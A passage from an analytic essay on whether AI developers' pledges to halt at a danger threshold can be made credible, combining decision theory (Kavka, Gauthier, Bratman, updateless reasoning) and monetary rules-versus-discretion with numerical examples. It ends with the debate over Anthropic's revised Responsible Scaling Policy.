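Bonds, delegation and burned bridges all work by changing the pledger's options or payoffs at the threshold. Some philosophers think a rational pledger could do without them. In the opening example, the company continues because, once others have trusted it, continuing brings 105 and halting only 75. These philosophers deny that rationality requires the company to recalculate at that point. They think it can rationally halt if it had good reason to resolve to do so and everything has turned out as it expected.

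The dispute belongs to the study of dynamic choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), a person has a dynamic choice problem when each choice in a series seems to serve his concerns well but the series as a whole serves them badly. The company has such a problem because others foresee that it will not halt, which leaves it with 70 instead of 75.

### Three ways past the Sirens

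In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his men's ears with wax and orders them to tie him to the mast. *"Eyes Open" Self Control* recounts that the philosopher Jon Elster took this as the archetype of a choice made by someone who expects to be weak later.

Ulysses could have approached the Sirens' island in three ways. A naive chooser adopts the plan that looks best now without asking whether he will follow it, so a naive Ulysses would sail in untied, intending to hold his course, and drown. A sophisticated chooser predicts what he will want later and considers only plans he will carry out. The actual Ulysses was sophisticated, since he expected to give in to the song and had himself tied to the mast. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, McClennen (1990) defends a third type, the resolute chooser, who adopts the best plan and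 then keeps to it because he adopted it, even where he would choose differently if he were starting afresh. A resolute Ulysses would listen to the song and steer past the island without ropes.

A naive company would sincerely promise to halt and then continue. Anyone who could foresee this would not trust it, so it would get 70. A sophisticated company would either say nothing and get 70, or pay for a commitment device. If the device cost 2, the company would get 73. A resolute company would get the full 75 if others could tell it was resolute.

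Many people seem to choose resolutely, at least in the laboratory. Hey and Panaccione (2009), in *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated*, had people make a series of decisions about allocating a sum of money. They classified most of their subjects as resolute, a significant minority as sophisticated, and few as naive or myopic. But this kind of experiment cannot show whether resolute people are rational or merely stubborn.

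### The toxin puzzle

Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, reduced the problem to a single intention. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention, and if you pass, the money will be in your account by ten the next morning, hours before you are due to drink. You keep the money whether or not you drink the toxin.

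You would gladly be ill for a day to become a millionaire. But you know tonight that once the money has arrived, you will have no reason to drink, because drinking will only make you ill. If you plan to change your mind after midnight, you do not now intend to drink, and the scanner will detect that. The contract forbids outside help, such as hiring a hitman to kill you if you don't drink or a hypnotist to implant the intention.

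Kavka concluded that intentions are only partly under voluntary control. He took them to be dispositions to act that are based on reasons for acting, and held that people can't form an intention just because having it would benefit them, any more than they can form a belief for that reason. In the toxin case, you have excellent reasons to intend to drink the toxin but no reason to drink it.

The company is in the same position if other people can see through insincere pledges. The 35 corresponds to the million dollars, and the 30 it gives up by halting corresponds to the day of illness. The company would like to intend to halt, but it expects to have no reason to do so once it reaches the threshold.

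### Threats that one should make but not carry out

Kavka had already found the same split in nuclear deterrence. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. It must really intend to do so, because its enemy would probably discover a bluff through leaks or espionage. If the attack came anyway, retaliation would kill many millions of innocent people, and the nation would have conclusive moral reasons against it. Kavka drew three paradoxical conclusions about such cases:

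- It can be right to form an intention to do something that it would be wrong to do.
- A rational and morally good agent cannot form that intention, although a vengeful one can.
- It can therefore be right for a good agent to try to corrupt itself.

The first conclusion contradicts the common view that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong. That view is usually right, because an intention matters mainly through the act that follows from it. But an intention can also affect other people directly, even if nobody acts on it, as it does here by preventing a war.

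A halt pledge reverses the moral position of a retaliatory threat, since the act that the pledger will later want to avoid is usually the one everybody else hopes for. The pledger doesn't have to become morally worse to keep it, but may still need to become a different kind of agent. Strategists had considered handing a threat over to people eager to punish or to machines that retaliate automatically. Kavka added a third option, the defender's own future self, and pointed out that one can shape that self only indirectly, as a lazy student does by enrolling at a college full of hard workers. A company might similarly hire cautious engineers in the hope of becoming cautious itself by the time it reaches the threshold.

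### Gauthier's test

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, rejects the idea that a rational agent has to work around its own rationality. He adapts Hume's story of two farmers. My crops will be ready next week and yours in two weeks, and we both do better if we harvest both crops together. You will help me if you expect me to help you afterwards. But I am about to sell my farm and retire to Florida, so once you have helped me, helping you would be work with no benefit to me. You are a good judge of sincerity and I am a poor liar, so you can tell that I would not return the help, and we each harvest alone.

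Gauthier thinks that I have misunderstood my own reasons. His argument has four steps:

1. My aim is that my life should go as well as possible.
2. To assure you sincerely that I will help, I must believe that I will have sufficient reason to help when the time comes.
3. If I judge every act only by what follows from it, I can't believe this, so I lose your help and my life goes worse.
4. A way of deliberating should therefore count as rational if using it serves my aim best, including through the assurances it makes possible. An act is rational if deliberation of that kind supports it.

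I should therefore do what I committed to do if, when the time comes, that leaves me better off than I would have been with no commitment. I could do even better by accepting your help and then driving off to Florida, but I can't choose that course in advance, because nobody can sincerely promise to help while planning not to.

By the same test, you should drink the toxin, since a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. Gauthier supports this with a variation in which you can prove your intention to the donor by spending the night strapped to a couch, with a timer set to pour the toxin into your mouth in the morning. Most people would think the million dollars worth it. Making up your mind to drink gets you the same money without the night on the couch, so Gauthier thinks it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin".

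The opening example also passes the test. Keeping the pledge brings 75, more than the 70 from never having made it, so the company should halt even though continuing would bring 105. The same holds at any danger level between about 8 and 20 per cent, the range in which the company would otherwise need a penalty to stop.

Gauthier imagines an objector, who he says might be the philosopher Derek Parfit. The objector grants that believing it is rational to help you benefits me, and that I should adopt the belief if I can, but insists that the belief is false. Gauthier does not find this position inconsistent, but he replies that it makes rational deliberation self-defeating and that we should prefer an account that does not. Beliefs can be judged by their truth, whatever good they do us, but he sees no comparable standard for single acts that is independent of a good way of deliberating. A critic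 who thinks an act's consequences provide such a standard has no reason to accept this reply.

### Commitments that turn out badly

Gauthier's test treats promises and threats differently. Suppose our two farms share a lane, and I threaten to let it fall into disrepair if you stop helping to maintain it. If you stop anyway and I carry out the threat, I lose the use of the lane. I would have been better off making no threat and maintaining the lane alone, so under the test I should not carry it out. A threat has to be carried out only when it has failed to deter, whereas a halt pledge normally has to be kept after it has won trust, so it is the kind of commitment that tends to pass the test.

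However, the test favours keeping a halt pledge only while the agent is better off for having made it. In one of Gauthier's examples, a person promises to return a favour. The exchange has an 80 per cent chance of being worth 8 to him and a 20 per cent chance of being worth nothing. The promise looks worthwhile because he expects 6.4 on average, compared with 5 if he makes no promise. But if he is unlucky, keeping the promise leaves him worse off than if he had never made it, so the test no longer requires him to keep it. His partner foresees this and refuses, because she expects 8 from a promise with that exception and 9 from no exchange.

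The company can lose an advantageous pledge in the same way. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that tests at the threshold will put the danger at 2 per cent instead of 10, and the company plans to halt only if they put it at 10. Others then expect a halt four times in five, so suppose their trust is worth 28 to the company instead of 35.

| Result of the tests | Total with the pledge | Total without it |
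|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent danger (four chances in five) | 68, halting | 70, going on |
| 2 per cent danger (one chance in five) | 122, going on | 94, going on |
| Average | 78.8 | 74.8 |

The plan is worth 4 more than making no pledge. But when the danger turns out to be 10 per cent, halting brings 68, less than the 70 the company would have had without a pledge. Gauthier's test then allows the company to continue. Others can work this out, so they do not trust the company, and it gets 74.8. On these assumptions, the plan fails whenever the chance of a reassuring result is above one in seven.

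Gauthier had earlier held the stricter view that an agent should carry out any plan it had good reason to adopt, provided that the situation is the one it foresaw. In an example from Parfit (2001), someone keeps threatening to set off bombs to make me his slave. He can partly read my character, so my best protection is to become someone who ignores threats. One day, in a momentary lapse, he threatens to blow us both up unless I give him a coconut. On the stricter view, it would be rational to ignore him and die.

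On the revised view, it would not be rational, because the disposition has turned out to make my life worse. Gauthier also ruled out apocalyptic threats, which would bring disaster on the person who carried them out. But he allowed that a failed threat could be worth carrying out as part of a wider policy. A firm that always retaliates against price-cutters may lose money on one occasion and still be better off than if it had never had the policy. Similarly, a company that expected to reach many thresholds could accept the 68 on one occasion because the policy leaves it better off overall. This reasoning does not apply if only one threshold matters.

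Gauthier admitted that no account of reasons can guarantee that a successful agent does best as judged from every point in time. In *Devil's Bargains*, the philosopher David Lewis admired most of Gauthier's earlier paper defending deterrence but sided with Kavka.

### What is still in the agent's hands

The philosopher Michael Bratman objects that an agent deciding what to do controls only what happens from then on. At the threshold, others have already given or refused their trust, and halting cannot change that. In MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes on Bratman's argument, the worry is that strict resoluteness gives too little weight to our agency at the time of action, as if we were machines locked into a plan.

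Bratman (2005), in *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, also thinks that strict resoluteness resembles what J. J. C. Smart called rule worship. Smart was criticising people who follow a rule because it generally does good, even when they know that breaking it would do more good. Bratman applies this criticism to individuals and calls the fault "policy worship".

Bratman still thinks plans matter. People have limited time and attention, and they need to coordinate with others and with their later selves, so they do well not to reopen every decision. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, he argues that it is often reasonable to leave a plan alone out of habit, without deliberating about it. This argument would apply to a company that passed its threshold without discussing whether to halt, but with so much money at stake, a company's directors are almost certain to discuss it.

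Bratman's own example is a diner who has decided never to drink more than one glass of wine because he wants to work in the evening. When the waiter offers a second, he briefly prefers to have it, just this once. Bratman thinks the diner can rationally refuse if he would later regret drinking it and would be glad to have refused. A planner normally identifies with his later view of things, so the expected regret gives him a reason to discount his present preference.

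In the toxin case, you would not regret failing to drink. By the evening you have the million either way, and if you haven't drunk the toxin, you also feel well. Bratman's condition therefore allows you not to drink it.

Applied to halt pledges, the condition supports halting when the company's preferences have shifted temporarily, but not when the only change is that it has already received the benefit of being trusted. The company that counts delayed outcomes at half their value continues at a danger of 25 per cent, although it preferred halting beforehand, and it would regret the gamble once the pressure had passed. The company in the opening example would not regret continuing, because that choice brought it 105 instead of 75 by values it had held all along.

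Luck also makes regret an unreliable guide. At a danger of 25 per cent, three gambles in four end without a disaster, and the directors, who then have 100 instead of 40, may well be glad they gambled. Regret supports the halt only if they judge the decision by the odds at the time they made it.

Defenders of resoluteness can accept that an agent controls only the future. Gauthier agrees that halting will not win the company any new trust. He denies that this settles which reasons the company should act on, because others would not have trusted a company known to reason only from future consequences. His agent does drop a plan if circumstances turn out quite different from those it expected, or if keeping to the plan would be worse than never having adopted it.

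Kavka's distinction still holds after these replies. They show that a company benefits from being the kind that halts. Whether halting is also rational once the company has gained others' trust depends on whether "rational" describes single acts or ways of deciding, and neither side has an argument that the other must accept.

### Choosing by the earlier standpoint

Updateless decision theory applies the second option without Gauthier's exception for commitments that turn out badly. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed it on LessWrong in 2009. Under most theories, an agent revises its probabilities based on what it has learned and then picks the best act. An updateless agent instead compares policies, each of which specifies an act for every observation it might make. It picks the policy with the highest expected value according to the probabilities it held before it observed anything,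 and then follows it.

An updateless company would get the 78.8 that Gauthier's company has to forgo. It adopts the policy of halting at a 10 per cent danger and going on at 2 per cent. If the tests then show 10 per cent, it halts and accepts 68, although it knows that it would have had 70 without a pledge. The same policy brings a larger gain if the tests show 2 per cent, and the updateless company still counts that gain after learning that they showed 10. On Gauthier's revised view, the company is persisting in a course that it knows has failed. The theory must also specify which earlier standpoint counts. The day of the pledge is a natural choice, but an agent could go further back, and a different starting point may favour a different policy.

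Under the theory, the company should halt only if other people's trust depends on what it will actually do. Let p be the chance that they predict its conduct correctly, whether it is going to halt or go on. In the opening example, a policy of halting is worth 40 + 35p and a policy of going on is worth 70 + 35(1 − p). Halting is better only if p is above 13/14, or about 93 per cent. Below that, an updateless company goes on, because halting would raise the expected value of their trust by less than the 30 it would lose.

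Accurate prediction matters more here than in the toxin puzzle. If a day's illness is as bad as losing $10,000, you should drink even if the scanner is right only 51 per cent of the time, because the reward is a hundred times that loss. The company's reward for being trusted, by contrast, is barely larger than what it gives up by halting. A higher danger lowers the accuracy required. If the danger is 15 per cent, going on is worth only 55, and others' predictions need to be correct about 71 per cent of the time.

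Bratman's objection applies here too, since the others made their prediction long before the threshold. The updateless reply is that an accurate prediction depended on how the company decides, so accurate observers would not have trusted a company that decides to go on. On this view, the company should take that dependence into account when it evaluates its choice, even though halting now does not change the past. Gauthier relies on a similar assumption when he makes his farmer a poor liar. If a company can fool everyone, neither argument gives it a reason to halt.

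### When the leaders change

All these arguments concern a single agent who makes a resolution and later has to carry it out. Gauthier writes about a firm "or its officers" following a policy of retaliation, but he doesn't ask what happens when the officers leave. Bratman explicitly leaves open whether his arguments extend to the shared policy of a group or institution.

Kavka suggests that groups that decide collectively may be unable to bluff convincingly, which gives organisations one advantage. If a company's directors secretly plan to break a pledge, several people know and some may talk. But a leak can reveal only what the present directors intend. Others need to know how the people in charge will act when the threshold is reached, and the company may not have hired those people yet.

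Suppose the present leaders are resolute, but any successors would recalculate and continue. If others value the pledge according to the chance, k, that the present leaders will still be in charge at the threshold, their trust is worth 35k. Keeping the pledge then brings 40 + 35k, which exceeds 70 only if k is above 6/7. If there is a 10 per cent chance each year that the leaders will change, k falls below that level after about a year and a half. If the threshold is further off than that, even leaders who are still in charge when it arrives would fail Gauthier's test by halting, because doubt about their successors would already have reduced the trust they received.

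Turnover also weakens the argument from regret. A chief executive who expects to leave soon may not be there to regret continuing, and one who arrived after the pledge took no part in the resolution and inherits a choice between 40 and 70.

A resolution can outlast the people who made it if their successors treat it as binding. McClennen (1993), in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, distinguishes rules that constrain choice from maxims, which are only rough guides. He argues that people can often gain from living under constitutional practices, and that those who follow the standard theory of rational choice, which reduces every rule to a maxim, end up with a second-best outcome. New judges regularly apply precedents they would not have set themselves, because their training and colleagues lead them to regard precedent as binding.

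A company could try to recruit and promote people who regard a halt pledge that way, but a later board that did not want to halt could change the criteria for hiring and promotion. Unless something makes that difficult, outsiders have less reason to count on an organisation's resolution than on that of a person whose character they know.

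## The case for leaving the promise open to revision

Removing the option to continue, posting a bond and making a firm resolution all help to make a developer stop at its threshold. Whether it ought to stop there depends on how well it chose the threshold, perhaps years earlier and with less knowledge. If it chose badly, a pledge it can't break can bind it to the wrong act. It might reach the threshold, find the danger far smaller than it had feared, and have to give up a useful product for nothing. Or it might find that the safeguard it promised to wait for doesn't work, while another that nobody had thought of does.

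### Rules against discretion after 1977

Economists call this problem the choice between rules and discretion. A rule fixes in advance what policymakers will do, while discretion lets them decide case by case. *Rules versus discretion in monetary policy* (Fischer, 1988) traces the debate from the gold standard, whose vague rules governments did not follow, to Milton Friedman's arguments for rules. Friedman wanted the central bank to increase the money supply at a constant rate, partly because vague standards of success let central bankers escape scrutiny.

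Kydland and Prescott proved in 1977 that discretion can produce worse results than a rule, because people foresee how the policymaker will use it. Until then, proposals for rules had faced the objection that discretion seemed at least as good as any rule, since a policymaker with discretion can do what the rule would have prescribed and can do something else when that is better.

Rules have costs too. Mishkin (2018) argues in *Improving the use of discretion in monetary policy* that economists have miscast the debate, because a central bank can choose an arrangement between a policy rule and pure discretion. Two such arrangements date from the 1980s.

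One way to make a promise credible is to delegate the decision, for instance to Rogoff's inflation-averse central banker. But such a banker does too little to protect employment when an unexpected shock hits the economy. Rogoff therefore concluded that the banker should be more averse to inflation than society is, but only up to a point.

The other is an escape clause. Flood and Isard (1989), in *Monetary Policy Strategies*, favour combining discretion with a simple rule that outsiders can verify. Some shocks are so rare that nobody has enough experience to write a formula for them, and waiting for a formula would be harmful.

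### What an exception is worth

The opening example shows how much depends on who decides when the exception applies. Suppose that the company reaches its threshold and learns privately that the chance of disaster is either 2 or 18 per cent. Beforehand the two were equally likely, so the average is still 10. A disaster now also costs other people 1,000. If q is the chance of disaster, going on is still worth 100 − 300q to the company, but it costs others 1,000q on average. Leaving out the 35 that the company gains from being trusted, the results are:

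| | Danger of 2% | Danger of 18% |
|---|---|---|
| Going on, value to the company | 94 | 46 |
| Going on, expected harm to others | 20 | 180 |
| Going on, total | 74 | −134 |
| Halting, total | 40 | 40 |

Counting everybody, the company should go on at 2 per cent and halt at 18. Left to itself, it goes on in both cases, since even 46 is more than the 40 it gets by halting. Four arrangements then have these average values:

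- If the company always halts, the total is 40.
- If it has free discretion, it always goes on, and the total is (74 − 134)/2 = −30.
- If an accurate outsider decides whether an escape clause applies, the company goes on at 2 per cent and halts at 18, and the total is (74 + 40)/2 = 57.
- If the company decides for itself whether the clause applies, it gains 6 at the higher danger by claiming that the danger is low. It therefore always claims release, and the total is −30 again.

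A rigid pledge loses 17 compared with the best arrangement, but a clause that the company interprets for itself loses 87.

The company would also prefer the outside judge on the day it makes the pledge. Under that clause, it expects (94 + 40)/2 = 67 before counting the value of others' trust. If others value the pledge in proportion to the chance of a halt, which is now one half, their trust adds 17.5. The total is 84.5, compared with 75 from a rigid pledge and 70 from no pledge.

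If the outsider misjudges the danger with probability e in either direction, the clause is worth 57 − 104e, which is still more than a rigid pledge as long as e is below about 16 per cent. A needless halt loses 34 and a wrongful release loses 174, so the outsider should release the company only when it is at least 84 per cent sure that the danger is low.

Delegation can achieve the same result if the decision-maker sees the evidence. A safety board that counts a disaster as a loss of D halts at a risk of 18 per cent if D is above about 233, and continues at a risk of 2 per cent if D is below 2,900. Between those values, it makes the right choice in both cases. A board with a higher D always halts, which brings the total back to 40. Rogoff's central banker needed a limit on his aversion to inflation for the same reason.

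Like the bond described earlier, a fee for using the clause works even if only the company knows the danger. The company gains 54 by going on at 2 per cent and 6 at 18 per cent, so it will pay a fee between those amounts only when the danger is low. If the fee goes to the public, the total is again 57. If the company destroyed the money instead, a fee of just over 6 would still give a total of nearly 54. If the danger could take any value, the best fee would be about 46. The company would then go on only when the danger was below 4.6 per cent, the level at which going on and halting have the same total value.

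### When a simple cap is best

Sometimes a pledger can do without a judge or a fee. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, ask which choices people should take away from their future selves, if those selves will have useful information but will also face temptation. In their model, a person divides a sum between spending now, c, and saving, k. Just before choosing, the person learns privately how urgent present needs are. Call this θ, with an average of 1. The earlier self values each outcome at

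θU(c) + W(k),

while the later self, who makes the choice, values it at

θU(c) + βW(k).

U measures the satisfaction from spending and W the satisfaction from saving. β lies between 0 and 1, and a lower β means a stronger temptation. If an outsider could verify θ, a contract could state the right amount of spending for each value of θ. Since nobody can, the earlier self can only decide which amounts to permit.

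The model's main result is a cap on spending, with complete freedom below it. Let θ* be the greatest possible need. A tempted person whose need is above βθ* wants to spend more than even θ* would justify, so the earlier self knows that the request is excessive without knowing the true need. The best cap starts to bind at a somewhat lower need, the value of θ for which θ/β equals the average need among everyone the cap restrains.

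For example, suppose θ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5, β is 0.8, and U and W are logarithms. The earlier self wants the person to spend between 33 and 60 per cent of the money now, depending on need. Without a cap, the person would spend between 38 and 65 per cent. The best cap is about 56 per cent and binds half the time. If β is 0.6, the best cap falls to about 52 per cent and binds about 86 per cent of the time.

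A cap alone is best only if larger needs do not become rare too quickly. Below the point where the cap binds, the probability density of θ must fall by no more than (2 − β)/(1 − β) per cent for each 1 per cent rise in θ. That limit is 6 per cent when β is 0.8, and the condition is easier to satisfy when temptation is weak. If the condition fails, the earlier self can do better by also forbidding some intermediate amounts.

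The equivalent for a developer would be a ceiling on the size or ability of its models, with freedom to decide everything below it. The developer could not exceed the ceiling, whatever it said it had learned. Outsiders would have to check what it built but would not have to judge its reasons. Amador and colleagues suggest a similar use for their results in fiscal constitutions, where citizens cap the spending of governments that value spending more than the citizens do. Halac and Yared extend the approach to governments facing shocks that persist from one period to the next. Good or bad news about an AI model would probably persist too, since later models build on earlier ones.

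At its threshold, the company can only halt or go on, and it prefers to go on whatever it learns. A rule that only permits going on is therefore worth −30, and one that forbids it is worth 40, so forbidding is better. Amador and colleagues likewise found that with two possible levels of need and strong temptation, the best plan leaves a single choice. They also thought that with two levels, nobody would need to waste money to make a plan work. Ambrus and Egorov corrected this in *Comment on “Commitment vs. Flexibility”*, showing that the best arrangement can include deliberate waste. The fee that the company destroys is an example, since it raises the total from 40 to nearly 54.

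### Karnofsky's case against binding pledges

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, consisted largely of if-then commitments. If a model had a certain dangerous capability, work would wait until certain safeguards were in place. In February 2026 the company issued a version that no longer promised to pause. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Holden Karnofsky led the rewriting. He gave his own reasons for it the day the new version came out. In 2023 he had helped develop the idea of such policies with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities.

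Karnofsky now thinks binding commitments are harder to get right than he had supposed. A commitment makes it harder for a company to do the wrong thing later if the company foresaw events correctly, but if it did not, the commitment can get in the way of doing the right thing. People who find a requirement unreasonable may also satisfy its letter and ignore its purpose, and requirements that are burdensome but add little safety can turn people against safety rules in general.

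Karnofsky's examples come from inside Anthropic. The old policy made the company build better defences against users seeking help with chemical and biological weapons, which he counts as a partial success. It also led the company to concentrate on a few measures against model theft, such as limiting how fast data can leave its systems, and he worries that more ordinary security work suffered. The next level of safeguards would have required protecting the models against theft by states. He saw no plausible way to manage that within about two years except by pausing, possibly for years, or by slowing down almost as much.

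He also doubts that there will be a clear point at which models become dangerous. Anthropic introduced stronger protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk of its models helping to produce such weapons was low. Nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thinks a company that halted alone amid such uncertainty would look alarmist and encourage its rivals.

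He says unilateral halts were never a core aim. He hoped the policies would push companies to build safeguards, give regulators tested practices to copy, and spread agreement about the dangers. None of these aims required any company to stop while others continued. He accepts that a unilateral pause could be right in some circumstances, but has little confidence that anyone could define them in advance.

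This last point is the strongest argument for leaving the promise open, because neither an outside judge nor a fee can enforce a condition that nobody knows how to state. His examples are narrower and mostly show that a developer can name the wrong safeguards. The developer could correct that mistake by substituting better ones while keeping its promise to wait for them.

### METR's escape clause

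METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) partly supports his account of the original aims. It asks whether a developer is prepared to pause further improvements until its protections catch up, and sets an expectation that development will halt where tests reveal dangerous capabilities. But it notes that cautious developers might slow down while incautious ones rush ahead, and suggests an exception for that case.

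The exception allows developers to "continue scaling themselves" in some scenarios if they believe that "risks from other actors' continued scaling are unacceptably high" and have "exhausted other avenues for preventing these risks", including intensive campaigning for regulation. A developer using the exception must tell its employees, its board and state authorities that "their scaling is no longer safe". It must also keep working with governments to limit all developers, itself included, and accept accountability for the decision.

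This clause releases the developer when rivals continue, not when the danger proves small, so it addresses a different worry from the one in the numerical example. In the earlier race between two companies, the danger was the same whether one company continued or both did. A company that halted alone lost 40.5 without protecting anyone, so releasing it from its promise would have done no harm.

However, a second developer might make disaster more likely. If joining raises the chance of disaster from 10 per cent to q, the company gets 55 − 255q by joining and −11 by halting alone, so it wants to be released whenever q is below about 26 per cent. If we also count the loss of 1,000 to other people, but leave out the rival's own losses, release is justified only if q is below about 13 per cent. When q is between about 13 and 26 per cent, the company would therefore use the clause when it should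 not.

A clause of this kind can also bring about the situation it provides for. Currency pegs have the same weakness. If traders expect a government to devalue in an emergency, they demand higher interest rates, which can make the peg so expensive to keep that the emergency arrives. Similarly, two developers that each promise to halt unless the other continues could both halt. But if each expects the other to claim release, both will continue, and each developer's condition for release will be met.

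METR's requirement to announce that development is no longer safe could deter a developer from using the clause, since the alarm would harm the developer. Karnofsky now expects that such an announcement would alarm nobody in a political climate like that of early 2026. If he is right, the requirement would deter almost no one, and a developer could use the clause as readily at 18 per cent as at 2.

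### The critics' reply

In his April 2026 reply, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz was glad that Anthropic had announced the change openly and before it had to, instead of quietly rewriting the policy just before a release. But he argued that Anthropic had broken promises people had relied on and had made later cooperation between companies and governments harder.

According to Mowshowitz, hardly anyone was asking Anthropic to honour a senseless pause just because it had promised one. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, considered the old policy unworkable and thought abandoning it was right, but he still wanted the company held to account for making the promise. Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast like Ulysses. He objected when an employee described the new version as a search for the most effective firm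 commitments: "It's not a firm commitment if you are just playing around with different commitments."

LessWrong commenters made the same point. One imagined a website that assures a worried user it will never share private messages, then changes its privacy policy a week later and shares them. The privacy policy had always said it could change, but the user had asked what would happen to the messages. Another commenter thought that the if-then structure had been the main safety argument for the policy, and that people had chosen careers because of it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Mowshowitz quotes, added that people need to be able to rely on commitments even when conditions are unfavourable.

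Karnofsky replied that "revisable at any time" was a poor description of a change he had been pressing for since February 2025. He was also surprised at how few people gave specific examples of promises that had influenced their plans. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the new policy, conceded that much of the original text, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, had made the commitments look far more ironclad than they turned out to be, and that this showed poor judgement.

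A promise has some strength if loosening it takes at least a year of internal argument, because it still binds the company at any danger threshold reached during that year. But outsiders can count on the delay only if the rules guarantee it.

The two sides differ most over what should happen to a company that revises its pledge. Karnofsky wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that loosening a commitment is bad. He accepts that revising should involve some friction, though less than this change did. Mowshowitz replies that anger at broken commitments was what enforced them. In the numerical example, anger that amounted to a fee of between 6 and 54 would work, because it would deter the company from going on at 18 per cent but not at 2. If the anger disappears whenever the company has a plausible explanation, a revisable pledge does better than a rigid one only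 if outsiders can correctly tell good explanations from bad ones at least about 84 per cent of the time.

### GovAI's three options

Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, compare three options Anthropic had if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It could keep the pledge and pause, but it would then fall behind and, in the company's view, lose its ability to do safety research. It could keep the pledge and invoke the escape clause, but this would give it a reason to argue that its own models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the pledge openly, explain why, and add other measures.

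Williams and Freund prefer the third option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company will not keep. They reacted badly to the change at first and still see drawbacks. A pause would have been a credible sign of serious danger and might have moved others to act, but a report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies a release will not have the same effect. Other companies may also weaken their own pledges without offering anything in return. Williams and Freund were less troubled than some critics, partly because they had never thought a pause likely.

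In the numerical example, a company that judges its own clause and a company that drops its pledge act the same way at the threshold, and both produce −30. They differ in what other people believe beforehand. If a company openly drops its pledge, regulators and customers know they cannot count on a halt and can look for protection elsewhere.

The comparison omits the option of keeping the pledge and letting somebody else judge the exception, which is worth 57 in the example. Williams and Freund do show how far the new policy is from that option. Anthropic sets its own safety goals, assesses its own progress and decides what to remove from its published reports, and it promises independent review of those reports only in narrow circumstances. The company says no well-established organisations exist to do more. Williams and Freund answer that it could help create them by committing to work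 with them.

### Telling learning from reneging

A pledger may revise its promise for good reasons or bad ones, so outsiders need ways to tell which. One way, used in the opening example, is to ask whether the company would have wanted the exemption on the day of the pledge if it had known the news. When other people bear most of the harm, they should have a say in the answer. At a danger of 6 per cent, the company would have asked for an exemption, because continuing is worth 82 and keeping the pledge only 75. But once the harm to others is counted, continuing is worth 22 and halting 40, so the exemption would be wrong.

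The information that justifies a revision must also be new. METR was already warning in 2023 that less cautious developers might rush ahead, so the existence of competition could not count as a discovery by 2026. A developer could still have learned that competition was fiercer than it had expected, or that governments were less willing to act. But Karnofsky says that the lack of regulation was already known, and that the revision was mainly a response to flaws in the policy's design.

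A genuine lesson should change the part of the pledge it concerns. A developer that learns a safeguard doesn't work has reason to replace the safeguard, but has reason to drop the halt only if the developer has also learned that halting would do no good.

Lessons should sometimes make a pledge stricter. Someone with an unbiased estimate of a danger cannot expect the estimate to fall, just as the company in the example expects 10 per cent before it learns whether the figure is 2 or 18. If tightening and loosening were equally likely each time, five loosenings in a row would have a 1 in 32 chance of happening. A developer that set its first thresholds very low as a precaution could reasonably loosen them more often, but it should have said at the start that they were precautionary.

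The timing of a revision gives further evidence. METR asks developers to ensure that policy changes do not happen "in a rushed or opaque way". A revision made long before the threshold gives others time to stop relying on the pledge, but the company may still have profited from making it. Suppose the 35 it gains from trust builds up evenly until the threshold. At a danger of 10 per cent, a company that withdraws its pledge halfway there and later continues past the threshold gets 70 + 17.5 = 87.5, more than the 75 from keeping its word. It gains nothing by comparison only if it withdraws within the first seventh of the period.

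For that reason, what the company gives up when it revises is better evidence than what it says. It might return the benefits it received for the pledge, pay a fee agreed at the start, or let an outsider with nothing to gain decide whether the clause applies. In the example, a company that has found the danger to be 2 per cent can pay a fee of 46 and still be 8 better off than if it halted, while one that has found it to be 18 per cent would be 40 worse off.

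## Whether the threshold and the halt can be observed

A halt pledge can be enforced only if somebody recognises that the activity has reached the threshold and outsiders can see whether the pledger then stops. A fine does not deter a breach that nobody will notice, and a rival cannot respond to one. The hopeful results about rivals who fear the same disaster assume that both conditions hold. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms know exactly where the safety threshold is and, in the main version, see each other's speed at every moment. Sceptics doubt that real developers could have information nearly this good.

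### A threshold in a known place

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested what happens to promises when people don't know where a disaster begins. They had 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, play a game for money in groups of ten. Each student had €31 and could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, but if the group bought too few, each member lost €15. Before buying, each student proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips. Everyone saw the proposals and pledges, but neither were binding.

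In ten of the groups, everyone knew that the threshold was 150 chips. If each member buys 15, each pays €6, gets €7.50 back and ends with €32.50. A member who buys none while the other nine keep their word saves the €6 but causes the loss, and ends with €22.75. Members who expect the others to keep their promises therefore do best to keep their own. But if nobody buys any chips, each ends with €16, and no member can reach the threshold alone, so buying none is also an equilibrium.

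In another ten groups, the threshold was equally likely to lie anywhere between 100 and 200, and was drawn with a spinning wheel after everyone had bought chips. Within that range, one more chip lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each member. With the €0.05 payment, a chip that may cost €1 brings its buyer €0.20 and the ten members together €2. Not knowing the threshold therefore turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma, in which the group would do best to buy all 200 chips but each member does best to leave the expensive ones to the others.

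The remaining groups faced a loss of uncertain size, between €10 and €20, with either a known or an unknown threshold.

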